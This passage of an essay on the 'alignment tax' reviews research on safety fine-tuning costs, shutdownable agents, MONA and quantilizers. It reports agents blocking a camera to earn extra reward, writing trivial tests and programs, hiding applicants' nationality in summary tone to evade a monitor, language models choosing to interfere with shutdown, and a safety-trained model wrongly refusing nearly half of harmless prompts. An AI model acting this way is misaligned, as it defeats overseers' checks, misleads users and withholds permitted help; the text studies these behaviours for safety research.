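The safety data that removed more harmful answers also reduced accuracy more. Training on SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated them but lowered accuracy by about 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by about 30 points more than SafeChain, which had itself reduced them by about 30, but this further reduction came with a 24-point loss of accuracy rather than 7. Two results from different data sets aren't enough to establish a curve, but accuracy does seem to fall more steeply near full safety.

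Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, showed a similar pattern with DirectRefusal, each losing about 15 points on GPQA. SafeChain's results varied more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Their result doesn't establish a general law about safety, because some of the lost accuracy may come from the particular data used. DirectRefusal shows the model a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then stopping, which is poorly suited to competition mathematics.

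### Three attempts to recover the loss

Xie and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They suspected that safety data does damage because another model or a person wrote it in a style unlike that of the model in training. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite each example in its own words before learning from it. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The team found that the further training moved a model from its original style, the more its reasoning suffered.

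Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave the data alone and change the training steps. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, and a gradient tells the training program which direction of adjustment would change the error on the current examples fastest. The trouble comes when a step that improves refusals also undoes some general skill. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, computes gradients on small samples of general material, such as tests of truthfulness, and removes from each safety step any movement along those directions:

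new step direction = g − U(Uᵀg).

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-skill directions. In a model with only two parameters, for example, moving east might improve general skill. If training on the safety examples would move the model two units west and three north, the method removes the westward part and moves it only three north. The general-skill directions change as the model learns, so the training program must recompute them every few steps.

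*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction within reinforcement learning. A second language model grades each answer to a harmful request on whether the reasoning considers safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. Training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions at the same time. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety step, as in the example above. When they agree, it leaves the step unchanged. SAVeR² would therefore keep the eastward part of a step two units east and three north, which orthogonal projection would remove.

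The table gives average scores on general tests, in percentage points. The tests differ between methods, so only comparisons within a method mean much. For SAVeR², "ordinary safety training" is reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe answers.

| Method and model | Before | Ordinary safety training | New method | Tax left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal data | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
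| Refinement, s1.1-7B, STAR-1 data | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Refinement, s1.1-7B, R1-ACT data | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| Orthogonal projection, Llama3.1-8B | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 1.4 |
| Orthogonal projection, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 45.94 | 44.21 | 47.39 | −1.45 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 65.50 | 61.75 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 73.35 | 72.49 | 73.84 | −0.49 |

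Refinement recovers about three quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1, a data set whose refusals include reasoning from written safety policies. With STAR-1, the score on one test, MMLU-Pro, fell further, from 11.0 to 7.6. Xie and colleagues get their clearest result with R1-ACT, which teaches a model to assess the harm in a request before responding. Its average on three safety tests stays at 98.4% while accuracy doubles, so the frontier has moved. With DirectRefusal, the safety average falls from 99.5% to 96.3%, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from moving along the frontier. On a fourth safety test, however, the R1-ACT model still gives harmful answers to 40% of the questions, with or without refinement.

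For orthogonal projection, the table averages the six general tests that Sun, Zhang and colleagues report for their longest training sequence. The average score on their four safety tests is almost the same as with ordinary training (80.0% against 79.7% for Llama, 87.8% against 88.4% for Qwen), so this too looks like a better frontier. But Qwen scores lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than it does with ordinary training.

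Sun, Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is harder to interpret. They report that Llama's "average gain" rises from 19.74% with ordinary training to 32.98% with projection, but this averages percentage changes across both safety and general tests. One of the ten tests, SimpleQA, is a set of short factual questions on which Llama initially scores only 1.9%. Ordinary training lowers that score to 0.28% and projection raises it to 3.28%. These small differences are enormous as percentage changes, and they account for the whole improvement in the average. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would come out slightly ahead. The researchers warn readers to look at the tests separately.

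SAVeR² comes closest to removing the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues say that it "effectively" eliminates the tax, which is nearly true of average scores, but the models still get worse at particular skills. The 7B model drops from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the 14B model loses 3 points on MMLU. When the team trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

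The larger loss is in how the model handles harmless requests. In testing, the original 7B model wrongly refuses 4.67% of them. SAVeR² raises this to 47.67%, or to 22.33% if the training includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. The safety scores in the main comparison match the version trained without those prompts, so the model that seems to keep nearly all its reasoning ability apparently also refuses nearly half of these harmless requests. The test prompts resemble harmful ones on purpose, so ordinary users would meet the problem less often, but the model's reasoning ability doesn't help them when it refuses.

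Avoiding some of the performance loss requires more training time and compute. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' setup, ordinary fine-tuning takes 1 hour 49 minutes and projection takes 2 hours 56 minutes, while the older remedy of mixing in general data takes just over four hours. A large developer could easily absorb any of these training times. Training the 671-billion-parameter SAVeR² model required more substantial compute, with 500 steps on 1,024 specialized chips. Filters and classifiers that run alongside a model add further computing costs.

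### Training an agent not to resist shutdown

Refusing requests is only loosely related to the bounded designs that Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about. An agent that lets people switch it off is closer, since this limits what it will do to protect its plans. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues tried to train simple agents this way and measure how much performance they lost.

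Thornley and colleagues' agents move around a small grid and collect coins until time runs out. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, giving the agent more time to collect coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it nearly every time, because more time usually means more coins. Thornley and colleagues want an agent that does as well as it can in whatever time it has but is indifferent to how much time that is. They hope that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one wouldn't spend resources to get the long one.

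They train for this by making rewards depend on past choices. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, and in each run it receives

reward for a coin = λ^(n − i/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of earlier runs, n is the number of those that had this length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.9 in most of the experiments. Suppose there are two possible lengths, and the agent has made eight long runs and two short ones. If the next run is long, it earns 0.9³ (about 0.73) times the normal reward. If it is short, it earns 0.9⁻³ (about 1.37) times the normal reward. The agent can't tell which run in the series it is playing, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much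 as possible.

The agents learned this. In the example that Thornley and colleagues describe at length, the agents pressed the button about half the time and then went for the best coin within reach. They didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins. The researchers call these extra runs a small "shutdownability tax", which is a development tax in Leike's terms.

Their measure of usefulness leaves out another cost. They score an agent by the share of available coins it collects in the time it chose. In the example grid, the best coin is worth 3 on a long run and 2 on a short run. The ordinary agent always gets 3 and the indifferent agent averages 2.5, yet both count as fully useful. An employer would notice the difference, but it is debatable whether to call it a tax, since getting less done is part of accepting an early shutdown.

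A 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, extends the method to neural networks and language models. On new grids, the specially trained agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. By that measure, the alignment tax was negative. The language models were tested in a situation different from their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell to about zero. These results are encouraging for a method that needs so few resources, but a 30% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far more than most people would accept from a powerful agent.

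### Whether there is an aligned model to price

Defenders of the sharp-dichotomy view can accept every number above and still object that the alignment tax is the wrong measure. The formula subtracts an aligned model's score. If nobody can build an aligned model of the relevant kind, there is no score to subtract and the tax is undefined, which is worse than a high tax.

The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar drew up a set of cases for a debate on this point. In the worst case, nobody knows how to make an AI that is safe, general and broadly superhuman with any realistic amount of computing. In a slightly better case, people know how, but it takes between 100 and 10^25 times as much computing as an unaligned AI. Hebbar classes both cases as "alignment isn't solved". He speaks of an alignment tax only when the extra computing is between 1% and a hundredfold and developers are still competing,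 when it is so small that nobody cares, or when the leading group is far enough ahead to use the extra computing and still carry out a pivotal act.

Hebbar's cases help explain why people talk past each other about the alignment tax. Someone who thinks developers already face a tax they could bear will say the problem is competition. Someone who expects alignment to go straight from unsolved to nearly tax-free will find the tax a distraction. A third person might expect a heavy tax once alignment is solved, so that both problems need solving. Hebbar treats alignment as unsolved when the tax is above about a hundredfold. That threshold is partly a judgment about how large a tax anyone would accept, so the first two views differ less in kind than they first appear to.

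In the experiments on refusal, "aligned" means that a model turns down more harmful requests than before, though it may still answer some. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attacked their Qwen models with a program that searches for wording that will get a harmful answer. The program succeeded 82% of the time before safety training and 26% of the time after fine-tuning with projection. They caution that a useful model with good refusal scores may not be thoroughly safe.

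Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests why a model can learn to refuse with little loss of capability. They think safety training may mostly activate knowledge that the model already has. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about which requests are harmful, so it has little left to learn. Optimists can hope that honesty and deference to an overseer can be activated in the same way. But a model may be able to predict exactly what an obedient agent would do and still pursue something else, and none of these tests would detect that.

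Defenders of the graded-cost view reply that the figures refute a general law that safety must greatly reduce capability. I think they are right, and the law is worth refuting because people sometimes argue as if every gain in safety had to make a model less useful. The losses in the table shrank, in some cases to nearly nothing, when researchers changed how they trained the model but kept the same safety goal. That wouldn't happen if a given gain in safety always required the same loss of capability.

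However, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such a law. He claims that limits strong enough to contain a powerful planner would also stop it from planning. Training a model with a few billion parameters to decline a request doesn't test that claim. The shutdown experiments come closer, but they use a grid with a handful of coins and no overseer to outplan.

Leike expected these estimates of the alignment tax to go out of date. He wrote that the techniques that aligned models at the time would at some point stop working on more capable ones. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, human ratings are no longer enough to train them, and developers will need other AIs to help judge the results. In 2022 the tools for doing that well were still under development, so his drop from nine months to three is weak evidence of how long aligning such a model would take.

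## How far ahead an agent is trained to plan: a measured middle region

Shortening a model's optimization horizon is meant to limit how well it plans, unlike training it to refuse harmful requests, so it comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about. Ngo's imaginary scientist, which reasons extremely well for a few days and then loses track, is roughly an agent with a short horizon. A developer can also set the horizon, so she can train the same agent to look one, five, or fifty steps ahead and see at which settings it is useful and at which it misbehaves.

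In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained an agent to plan only one step ahead, with an overseer supplying the foresight it lacked. They call this method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In a small simulated world, they also lengthened the agent's planning horizon gradually and found a range of settings in which it does its job without cheating. Where that range begins and ends depends on both the overseer and the agent.

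### Where an agent's foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T),

where r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the sum runs to the end of the task, an action that earns nothing now can still be worth learning if it leads to a large reward later. A chess program learns to sacrifice a bishop this way. An agent can also learn to disable a sensor this way, if the broken sensor will let it collect rewards it hasn't earned.

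Farquhar and colleagues call the sensor case multi-step reward hacking, because at least two of the steps are needed together to earn the reward. Single-step reward hacking takes only one bad action, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for agreeing with a user who is wrong. They think multi-step cheats are harder to catch, because the early steps can corrupt the evidence an overseer would use to judge the later ones, and because a long sequence can end in a situation that nobody has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice it, which doesn't work for cheats they miss.

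MONA drops every term of the sum after r(i), which is the same as setting γ to 0. Later rewards then have no effect on what the agent learns to do now, so it has no incentive to disable the sensor. Unfortunately, it also has no incentive to do anything else that pays off later, which rules out most useful work. The overseer makes up for this by adding a second reward, and the agent learns to maximize

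r_I(i) + r_A(i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Suppose the agent is writing a financial report. Opening the right spreadsheet earns no immediate reward, but the overseer can see why it will help, so she approves. She doesn't approve of switching off the activity log, even if she doesn't realize it is the first step of a cheat, because she can't see how it helps with the report.

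In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". They think the second is much easier to control, because a person has to predict that an action will be valuable before training can reinforce it. For this to work, approval has to remain a prediction. The overseer may spend weeks on research, listen to the agent's reasons or consult a panel of forecasters, but she must not wait to see how the action turns out before rewarding it, since that would indirectly bring back the later rewards.

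Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later situations and rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof is short because later rewards don't appear in the objective. The agent still gains by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

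### The blocked camera

Camera Dropbox is a simulated world of 16 squares, which the team adapted from an earlier toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. It contains two boxes, and the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera records a box going in. The researchers want the agent to push in one box. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues after the first box goes in, and the agent can push in both.

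Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25. The honest route scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the cheat scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. A second box is worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so under ordinary training cheating scores higher whenever there is time for it.

The overseer in this world is a calculation. The researchers want the first box to earn 1 point and each further box to lose 1. They worked out the best way to play under that scoring, calculated how good each position is for an agent that plays this way, and used those values as the approval. Adding random noise to the values simulates an overseer with worse judgment.

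To try horizons between a single step and a whole episode, let M be the number of steps whose rewards count. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

r_I(i) + γ·r_I(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_I(i+M−1) + approval at the end of those M steps.

With M = 1 this is MONA, and with M as long as the episode it is ordinary training. Lowering γ would make later rewards fade gradually, whereas M cuts them off at a fixed point. (The gridworld program is slightly different from the formula. It adds the approval to the reward at every step and then plans M steps ahead.)

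With a perfect overseer, the agent can do the job properly at M = 1, because the approval leads it towards the hole one move at a time and gives it no reason to block the camera. As the horizon gets longer, it starts to cheat. With a noisy overseer, the agent often fails at short horizons, because the hole is too many steps away for the reward to count and the approval is too unreliable to guide it there. At medium horizons it delivers one box as intended, and at long horizons it blocks the camera. These ranges overlap because the agent can start from many positions, some closer to the hole than others.

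The second stage is a middle region, with M in place of the x of the one-limit model. Its lower edge depends on the overseer. When the researchers added more noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a horizon at which it performed well and didn't cheat.

In this world, an overseer with poor enough judgment is worse for safety than no overseer. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but it cheated less than an agent whose overseer was very noisy, with a typical error of 0.9 on a scale where a box is worth 1.

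The upper edge of the middle region depends on how many steps the cheat takes. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used four translucent boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the cheat required, the longer the planning horizon could be before the agent cheated. Enlarging the grid lengthened both the honest route and the cheat, and the results stayed much the same. These findings suggest that the middle region is wide when cheating takes many more steps than honest work.

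In a gridworld, a researcher can count those steps. Elsewhere nobody knows how long the shortest cheat is, and Farquhar and colleagues say developers will have to guess conservatively. The developer in the earlier example could only set x to within 0.05, but at least knew where the region ended. A more capable agent might also find a shorter cheat or get more done in each step, which would make a previously safe horizon unsafe.

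A longer horizon also doesn't always make the agent more useful. The researchers construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would have this effect. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. Only an agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path because its total is higher.

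The same kind of luck can work against safety. A move that looks good for other reasons may happen to set up a cheat, and an agent with a short horizon may then be close enough to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for cheats, because long, convincing cheats are hard to find by accident. When M is above 1, rewards beyond the agent's horizon can also affect it indirectly. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes into account what it will do at the next step, when it will be looking one step further. The researchers expect this effect to be less harmful than ordinary training but hard to predict.

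Another experiment in this world tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the cheat. The researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to deliver one box, in about as many training steps as a new network needs to learn the task.

### What the short horizon cost in coding and lending

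Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks of two steps each. They gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same rewards, and the only difference was whether the reward for the second step affected what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the coding task, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A separate copy of Gemini checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for each character of code.

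After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Given the problem of sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes out as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned whatever list it received. This program passes all ten tests and is eight characters shorter than one that calls Python's sorting function, which reduces its penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent called the sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always return the same value.

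Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward than MONA but did worse on tests the researchers had held back, which are the results that matter to anyone who wants working programs. If the ordinary agent is the unaligned model in the alignment tax formula, MONA's tax is positive when Φ is the training reward and negative when Φ is performance on the held-back tests.

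The set-up helped to produce this result. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer, which gave training something to improve. They report that without that instruction, ordinary training still leads to cheating, but the model learns nothing new with MONA. MONA's only advantage in that case is that it does no harm.

In the lending task, the agent first summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any hint of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the application after reading only its own summary. It gets 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. In the artificial data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones is always correct, while deciding by the applicant's cash flow is correct only 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality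 is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, which let it score close to 1 without setting off the monitor. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Changing the nationalities on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged at about 0.4.

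MONA loses useful performance in lending, which it didn't in coding. The ordinary programmer got its extra reward from programs that didn't work, while the ordinary lender got its extra reward from correct predictions, because the researchers built the data so that nationality predicts how the loan turns out. A bank that cared only about repayment would be giving up about 30 percentage points of accuracy to obey a rule against discrimination when discriminating is profitable. Whether to call that loss an alignment tax depends on whether "usefulness" means what the bank earns or what the overseer asked for.

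The monitor may have had little effect on the slanted summaries, which the researchers describe as evading it. They once accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding the agent for discussing nationality, and the ordinary agent still kept nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment does show that ordinary training can teach a model to leave itself hidden messages.

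The team designed these tasks to make cheating profitable and easy to see, but cheating didn't appear in every task they tried. In an auction task that they left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other repeatedly and could have agreed to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The coding result is therefore weak evidence about how often MONA would beat ordinary training on tasks that weren't chosen for their loopholes.

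Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using a weak monitor as part of the reward in ordinary training. An agent that loses points when a scanner finds malicious code may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. MONA avoids the problem as long as compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer.

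### Six ways to produce approval

An overseer can arrive at her approval in many ways, and some of them undo the benefit of the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves an action if it would help her do so.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
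3. She relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers.
4. She finishes the task herself from that point, in a simulator or in the real world, and bases her approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she bases her approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and she calculates her approval from the final reward in the way that ordinary training would.

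The last of these amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is very safe but restricts the agent to steps in plans that the overseer could carry out herself. The researchers expect the second often to be the right choice, and they used it for coding and lending. That option assumes plans are easier to judge than to make, an assumption Yudkowsky attacked with his air-conditioner example. MONA depends on this assumption less than a method that requires the overseer to certify a whole plan as safe. If she can't understand a step, she withholds approval and the agent doesn't learn it, so her ignorance makes the agent less capable before it makes the agent dangerous. She can still mistakenly approve something harmful because it looks helpful.

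A better predictor lets the agent learn cleverer plans, but the overseer then has to worry about what the predictor is predicting. In the lending task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would use their forecast as its approval and so reward the cheat without understanding it.

The team tested a version of the fourth method on the lending task. A frozen model, which was not trained during the experiment, made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it soon learned to slant its summaries by nationality again. Although the frozen model had not been taught to look for hints, it responded to the tone of the summaries, and the agent learned to use that. A one-step horizon therefore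 doesn't prevent this cheat once the approval depends on outcomes.

Ordinary training had produced the same cheat in a similar way. Early on, the ordinary agent's summaries influenced the frozen model's decisions nearly as well as the agent's own, so the cheat needed little cooperation between the two steps. Later the agent became better than the frozen model at using the hints in its own summaries. Whether a cheat takes one step or several can thus depend on how the overseer measures success, so the boundary of what MONA prevents is less clear than the definitions suggest.

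### Perfect approval and learned approval

An agent with a one-step horizon can still be capable. Suppose the overseer's approval for each action equals the total reward that a perfect player would go on to earn from the resulting position. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus approval then chooses the best action at every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with such ideal approval produces an optimal policy for the original task.

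The MONA paper also proves a result for imperfect overseers. If approval is based on exactly how well an expert would do from each resulting state, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert would. For example, suppose a chess player looks only one move ahead but knows exactly how often a grandmaster would win if she took over from each resulting position. If he always picks the move with the highest win rate, he plays at least as well as she does, and better whenever she would have overlooked that move. This makes MONA more promising than training an agent to imitate the expert, which can at best match her.

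These theorems require the overseer to know the exact value of every position without waiting to see what happens, which moves most of the planning from the agent to her. They also don't guarantee safety, because "optimal" here means earning the most reward, including reward from cheating. An overseer who perfectly predicted the points in Camera Dropbox would approve of blocking the camera. The agent behaved well in the experiments because the researchers calculated the approval signal from the behaviour they wanted.

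Real overseers would have to learn what to approve of. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, made a first attempt to measure what happens when they do. He repackaged DeepMind's public code and replaced the calculated overseer with simple statistical classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to a cheat. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

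| Training | One box delivered as intended (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7 | 91.5 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9 | 0.0 |

The first two rows come from results DeepMind had released, so they confirm the original finding but aren't an independent repetition. Only the third row is new, and it comes from a single run. Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one appears to destroy nearly all of the agent's usefulness while keeping all of its safety, as the sharp-dichotomy view predicts.

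But Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. An agent with roughly 1/650 of the practice might do badly under any overseer. The classifiers were also weak because they learned from only 512 examples. The zero in the last column is no more informative than the 11.9 because, as Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He tried budgets of up to 3,072 steps, which is too few to show whether longer training would teach the agent to do the job or to block the camera.

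The design also has a problem that longer training wouldn't fix. Somebody has to label examples of cheating to train a classifier that recognizes it, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work on cheats the overseer can't recognize. A better test would train the classifiers only on an overseer's judgments of which moves look useful, then check whether the agent finds a cheat that nobody had labelled.

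### Move 37

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that checked for each of the ten known tests and returned the expected answer, though the penalty for long programs made this a poor strategy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate, and smaller than an agent would need to do unacceptable damage. A weak agent's steps could be long, but they don't know how short a strongly superhuman agent's steps would have to be. A step long enough to hold a complete design for a nanosystem would also be long enough to hold the 1% of hostile planning that Yudkowsky warned Ngo about.

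The agent might also plan ahead even if training gives it no incentive to. Language models that learn to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs, because they imitate people who plan. An agent could acquire goals that differ from its rewards and act now to commit itself to pursuing them later. Ngo raised this objection to short-horizon training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues call the concern reasonable but don't think such planning will necessarily happen, and they designed none of their experiments to detect it.

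Even if MONA works as its designers hope, it sacrifices some capability, which they illustrate with a game of Go. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players thought was a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An overseer asked to approve the move when AlphaGo made it would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn.

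In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly, so a winning move can't be a cheat. In most other work the reward only approximates what people want. An overseer often can't tell whether a baffling action that earns a high reward is a brilliant idea or exploits a mistake in the reward, and MONA discourages both. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing the brilliant ideas for systems far more capable than people, where they expect the harm from a bad surprise to outweigh the benefit of a good one.

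An agent under this limit could still be superhuman in some ways. It could work faster and on a larger scale than its overseer, or think of a new strategy and explain to her why it would work. But it can't reliably learn plans whose merits nobody can see in advance, even with an explanation. Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires such a plan, and if he is right, MONA is too restrictive for that purpose. Carlsmith's many small improvements are easier to evaluate. A security engineer can usually see why a repair would make a program safer, even if she would never have found the fault herself, so an agent that makes such repairs might lose little by learning only what she can approve.

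## Other adjustable limits and where they fail suddenly

The optimization horizon is one of several numerical limits that a developer can loosen gradually. She can also let an agent pick only from the better part of a set of trusted actions, penalize it for drifting from a model she already knows, or cap how much it may change the world. If risk rises gradually as she loosens a limit, she can stop at the first sign of trouble, but if risk stays near zero and then jumps, she may get no warning.

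### Picking at random from the best of a trusted set

An ordinary optimizer ranks its options and takes the top one. This is dangerous when the ranking contains mistakes, because a badly overrated action is likely to come first. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might prefer a trade that also crashes the market.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a milder kind of optimizer. It starts from a trusted set of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it behaves more like an ordinary optimizer confined to the trusted set.

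Suppose the trusted set contains 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster. A person choosing from it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best 1,000 actions. If the disaster ranks among them, its chance rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times the person's. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks from the best ten, and the chance can be as high as 1 in 10, a thousand times the person's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that in general, expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted set. No other way of choosing from the trusted set achieves higher expected usefulness with the same guarantee.

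As q shrinks, usefulness grows much more slowly than this worst-case harm. If the usefulness of the actions follows a bell curve, the best tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the best thousandth average 3.37. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.001 therefore less than doubles the gain but multiplies the worst-case harm by a hundred. The actual harm may be much lower. If harmful actions are no more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere, harm stays the same at every q.

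Risk also can't rise suddenly as the developer lowers q, a guarantee few other limits offer. The best 5% of actions all belong to the best 10%, so halving q can at most double the expected harm.

But the guarantee covers only one choice. An agent that makes three decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as a person would. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when the ordinary actions in the trusted set tend to have very high or very low expected usefulness.

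The guarantee is also weak for plans that people would almost never think of. If a person would think of a plan once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of roughly a billionth to choose it reliably, and the harm bound is then a billion times the person's expected harm. Yudkowsky's pivotal acts are presumably such plans. For the everyday improvements Carlsmith has in mind, a q of 0.01 might be enough, because a competent engineer would think of a good repair one time in a hundred.

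### Staying close to a reference policy

Language model developers commonly use a related limit. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before training with the reward model.

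The usual measure of distance between the new model and the old one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give each answer than the old one was, and it is measured in nats. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each action in its top tenth ten times as likely, so its divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3 nats. With q = 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

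Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true performance changes along the way. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the true one. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the team then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning. The true score R followed

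R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's mistakes eat into the improvement.

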